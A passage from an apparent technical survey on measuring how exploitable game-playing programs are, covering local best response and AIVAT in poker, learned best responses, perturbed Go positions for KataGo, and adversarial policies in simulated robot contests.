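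LBR begins each hand by treating all the opponent's possible cards as equally likely. After each of the opponent's actions, it multiplies the probability of each pair of cards by the chance that the program would have acted that way with them. At its own turn, it assumes that neither side will bet again after its next action. The estimated value of a raise is then

f · P + (1 − f) · [ w · (P + b) − (1 − w) · (c + b) ]

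where f is the chance that the opponent folds, P is the pot, b is the size of the raise, c is the amount LBR must first add to match the opponent's bet, and w is its chance of winning if the opponent doesn't fold. LBR compares this with the value of calling and takes the best action, or folds if every other option would lose money.

Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds and LBR can check or bet 10. If the opponent would fold 40% of the time and LBR would win 45% of the hands where the opponent calls, betting is worth 4 + 0.6 × (9 − 5.5), or 6.1 big blinds. If LBR would win 55% of all hands without a bet, checking is worth 5.5, so LBR bets.

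LBR follows the rules of poker, so its average winnings can't exceed those of a true best response. They are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, as an adversary's win rate is in Go. The table shows LBR's average winnings against four programs, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The last program distinguishes every possible hand but plans for only a few bet sizes.

| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Full-cards program |
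|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| 56 bet sizes, from the first round | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| Pot-sized or all-in bets, from the third round | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, from the third round | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 competition, where fewer than 24 units per hand separated the top three. LBR shows that each would lose more than 3,000 units per hand to its worst-case opponent, over four times what it would lose by folding every hand. Act1 lost to Slumbot in the competition but lost less to LBR. Act1 may therefore be less exploitable, but this is uncertain because LBR gives only a lower bound on how much each program can lose.

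The bounds depend heavily on LBR's settings. LBR is greedy and often bets too early, before it has much information about the opponent's cards. Making it wait until the third round raised its winnings against Slumbot from 763 to 3,763. Limiting it to pot-sized and all-in bets raised them even further, although a true best response can never do worse with more options.

LBR can also miss a weakness entirely. When limited to the few bet sizes the full-cards program plans for, LBR lost 536 units per hand, while a full best response won 90. Once LBR could use other bet sizes, it won 2,403. An experimenter who tried only the first setting might have concluded that the program was nearly unexploitable.

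LBR is simple but uses a lot of computation. For each bet size, it may need to compute the program's response with each of 1,326 hands. With 56 bet sizes, this can take about 74,000 times as much computation as an ordinary match. Some programs compute their strategy for all hands at once, which reduces the factor to about 57. In both cases, LBR uses far more computation than the program it tests, so its results don't show that a challenger with the program's computing budget could win as much.

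### Taking luck out of the results

A player with good cards can win a hand despite playing it badly. In a *duplicate* match, the players play each deal twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. Suppose a challenger wins 30 big blinds with the better cards and loses 24 with the worse ones. It has gained 6 over the two hands, and the luck of the deal has largely cancelled, as the advantage of colour does when two Go players swap colours for a second game.

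For most results, Lisý and Bowling used 50,000 duplicate deals, each played in both seats. They also averaged over all the hands the opponent might have held, given its actions. Together, the two methods narrowed their confidence intervals by about 20%, a reduction that would otherwise have taken about 56% more hands.

Much of the luck remains, because good poker players also choose their actions partly at random. In 2015, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin, yet the result was only borderline statistically significant.

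Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) developed a stronger correction called *AIVAT* (action-informed value assessment tool). After each random event, it compares the estimated value of what happened with the average over everything that could have happened, and subtracts the difference from the final result. It does this for the cards and for the random choices of any player whose strategy the experimenter knows.

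Suppose, for example, that the last card helps a player 20% of the time. The estimated value of the hand is +9 chips if it does and −1 if it doesn't, an average of +1. If the card helps and the player wins 10 chips, AIVAT subtracts 8 (9 − 1) to correct for the good luck and records +2. If it doesn't help and the player loses 2 chips, AIVAT adds 2 to correct for the bad luck and records 0. The average result is +0.4 chips either way, but the correction reduces the gap between the two results from 12 chips to 2.

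AIVAT also averages over the other private cards the known player could have held while taking the same actions. The opponent couldn't have seen the difference, so they would have acted the same way.

In a test on a million hands of no-limit hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation per hand from 26.0 chips to 8.1, or from about 13 big blinds to 4. Measuring a win rate to within 0.05 big blinds per hand, with 95% confidence, would take about 259,000 hands without AIVAT and 25,000 with it. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), AIVAT worked even better with DeepStack, a stronger poker program, and better value estimates generally remove more of the luck.

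If the experimenter chooses the value estimates before seeing the results, the corrections average zero however bad the estimates are, so they don't favour either player. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) instead adjusted the estimates after seeing the results of 10,000 hands between the program Pluribus and human experts. When they chose estimates that made the corrected results vary as little as possible, every player appeared to win more than 2,000 units per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With other adjustments, they could appear to prove that any given player had won, and also that the same player had lost.

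In the same study, Kim and Sandholm gave less weight to hands whose value estimates were uncertain. This cut the number of hands needed by up to 43%, but it can bias the result.

In principle, an experimenter could use AIVAT in Go to correct for luck in the players' random choice of moves, if the probability of each move is known. The win rate would stay unbiased even if AIVAT used the victim's own estimates of who is winning, whereas using those estimates to decide unfinished games can give the win to the wrong side. But KataGo misjudges cyclic attacks so badly that using its estimates would probably remove little of the luck, and might add to it.

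### A learned best response for many games

LBR relies on a simple rule about how a poker hand will continue, which has no obvious equivalent in other games. Timbers and colleagues replaced the rule with a neural network that learns from play against the frozen program. Their method, *ISMCTS-BR*, combines the network with a tree search that closely resembles A-MCTS, the search that base-adversary uses. The main addition is a step for hidden information. Before each walk down the tree, the search randomly draws the opponent's hidden cards, using probabilities based on the program's strategy and its actions so far. Games like Go have no hidden information, so they don't need this step.

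The team first tested the method in three games small enough for an exact answer. These were *Leduc poker*, which has six cards; *Goofspiel*, in which players bid cards for points; and *Scotland Yard*, a chase across a map, played on four small maps. The method found 95% to 99% of the possible winnings against programs that move at random. In Goofspiel and Scotland Yard, it found 95% to 99.9% against programs that an equilibrium-finding algorithm had improved for ten rounds.

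Checking against known answers also helped the team develop the method. The version published in 2022 found 97% of the possible winnings against a limit hold'em player who always calls. Because the exact maximum is known, the missing 3% must be due to a shortcoming in the attack.

The training curve of a learned attack shows how long the attack takes to exploit a player, which the final exploitability figure leaves out. In Leduc poker, a player who always folds has an exploitability of 1, and a program improved for seven rounds by the equilibrium-finding algorithm has 1.01. The learned attack took longer to exploit the second program, whose mistakes are less obvious.

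Results for larger games are harder to judge. The learned attack won 1,259 units per hand against a reconstruction of Slumbot, more than LBR had won when it could bet from the first round. But LBR won 4,020 against the original program after its designers made it wait before betting. If the reconstruction is faithful, the learned attack found less than a third of the weakness that LBR, a well-tuned simple rule, had already exposed. However, the learned attack needs much less knowledge of the particular game.

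Timbers and colleagues attacked two Go-playing replicas of AlphaZero whose value outputs were trained differently. Each replica searched 800 visits per move. The attack won about 20% of games against the standard version and 40% against the variant. The variant won 77% of its games against the standard version, so the team concluded that the stronger program was more exploitable. But both of the attack's win rates are below 50%, so neither gives a useful bound on exploitability. They may only show which program was harder for this attack to learn to beat.

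The team then trained the attack on a curriculum, first against a program with one visit, then against 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. Timbers and colleagues report that this raised the results to "around 90%" but don't name the search budget. Wang and colleagues read the published graph as 90% without search and 65% with 800 visits, which would put the exploitability at at least 0.40 and 0.15, respectively. As in the KataGo experiments, whether the attack revealed any weakness depended on the training schedule.

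The attack trained for 100,000 steps, an eighth of the usual number for AlphaZero. It used about 128 chips to play its training games, while Timbers and colleagues used 4,000 chips of an older type for each replica's games. The attack therefore probably used much less compute, but the comparison also depends on how long each run took. The Go scores are averages over the last five updates of the attacking network, so they don't depend on one lucky checkpoint.

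### Adding stones to a position

Some tests look for positions in which a program fails, whether or not an opponent could bring them about. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from recorded Go games and added one or two stones that should make no difference. The attack succeeded if the program then made an obvious mistake.

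The hard part is checking automatically that the added stones are meaningless and that the move is a mistake. Lan and colleagues used a strong program with 800 visits as an *examiner*. Each added stone had to lie inside one player's territory and leave the examiner's estimate almost unchanged, as if the player had passed. An example counted only if the program under test chose a good move in the original position and a move the examiner rated much worse in the altered one.

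The same stones can mislead the examiner, so the team made it also consider the best move from the original position. With this hint, the test can find mistakes even when the examiner and the tested program use the same network.

In one example, KataGo with 50 visits could capture a large white group. After the team added one black and one white stone in unimportant places, KataGo instead saved four of its own stones and gave up far more territory. The attack found such a position for KataGo with 50 visits in 58% of recorded AlphaGo Zero self-play games. Without search, the success rate was over 90% for the networks of all four programs tested. Amateur players checked a sample and agreed that the program's move was clearly inferior in 90% of cases. The method also succeeded on half of the data for *NoGo*, a related game in which captures are illegal.

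The 58% figure shows that mistakes exist close to ordinary positions, but not how often they occur. One black and one white stone can be placed on 100 empty points in 9,900 ways. If a program had a 1 in 10,000 chance of erring in each altered position, independently of the others, a search through all 9,900 would still find a mistake about 63% of the time.

This attack does not give a bound on exploitability, because the attacker places stones for both sides and the altered position never has to occur in the game. But it can quickly produce many clear mistakes, which developers could use as training examples. It is usually more than 100 times faster than trying every combination.

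### Simulated robots

The idea of an adversary that wins by legal play alone came to Go from simulated robot contests. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked programs that controlled human-like robots. These programs had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps, while each adversary trained for 20 million. The adversaries could observe the victim's actions but had no access to its network, so they had less information than those in the KataGo experiments.

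In the game *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner wins by crossing a line and a blocker wins by stopping it. A normal blocker won 47% of games against the victim, which played the runner. The adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up, by lying on the ground in contorted positions that made the runner fall over. Each percentage comes from 1,000 games, so the margin of error is about 2 or 3 percentage points.

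To find out why this worked, they hid the adversary's position from the victim and showed the victim a fixed, typical position instead. The victim then won 99% of games against the adversary. Against the normal blocker, hiding the opponent's position raised the victim's losses from 47% of games to 78%. The adversary was therefore winning by affecting what the victim saw rather than by blocking it. This test wouldn't work in Go, because a player who can't see the opponent's stones can't play.

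Gleave and colleagues also tested whether any strange behaviour was enough to win. Opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games in *You Shall Not Pass* and in sumo wrestling, but 30% to 50% in a penalty shootout. A high score in the shootout would therefore be weaker evidence that the adversary had found a particular weakness, as with the scripted attacks on KataGo without search.

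The 86% doesn't convert directly into exploitability because the runner and the blocker have different tasks, and nobody knows how often a blocker would win under perfect play. In Go, swapping colours solves this problem, but here the victim had learned only one of the two roles. Sumo treats both players alike, so two optimal players would score equally on average.

Draws matter in sumo because a match that reaches its time limit has no winner. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half, an adversary's exploitability bound is its average score minus one half. Against one sumo victim, the adversary won 45% of games by kneeling in the middle of the ring. That win rate alone gives no useful bound, but the bound would be positive if more than 10% of the games were draws. Chess needs the same scoring. An adversary that wins 40% of games, draws 40% and loses 20% has an average score of 0.60, so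 the bound is 0.10.

The adversary received the same reward for a draw as for a loss during training, so it had no incentive to stall, unlike gift-adversary during part of its training. This can also make the attack look weaker than it could be, because an adversary trained this way may lose games it could have drawn.

Whether an attack counts can depend on the rules here too. Under the original sumo rules, a match was a tie if a player fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted this as a loss for the player who fell, so that an adversary could win without contact. Against another victim, the kneeling adversary won 88% of the time because the victim fell over while trying to tackle it. Any of those falls that came before contact would have been ties under the original rule.
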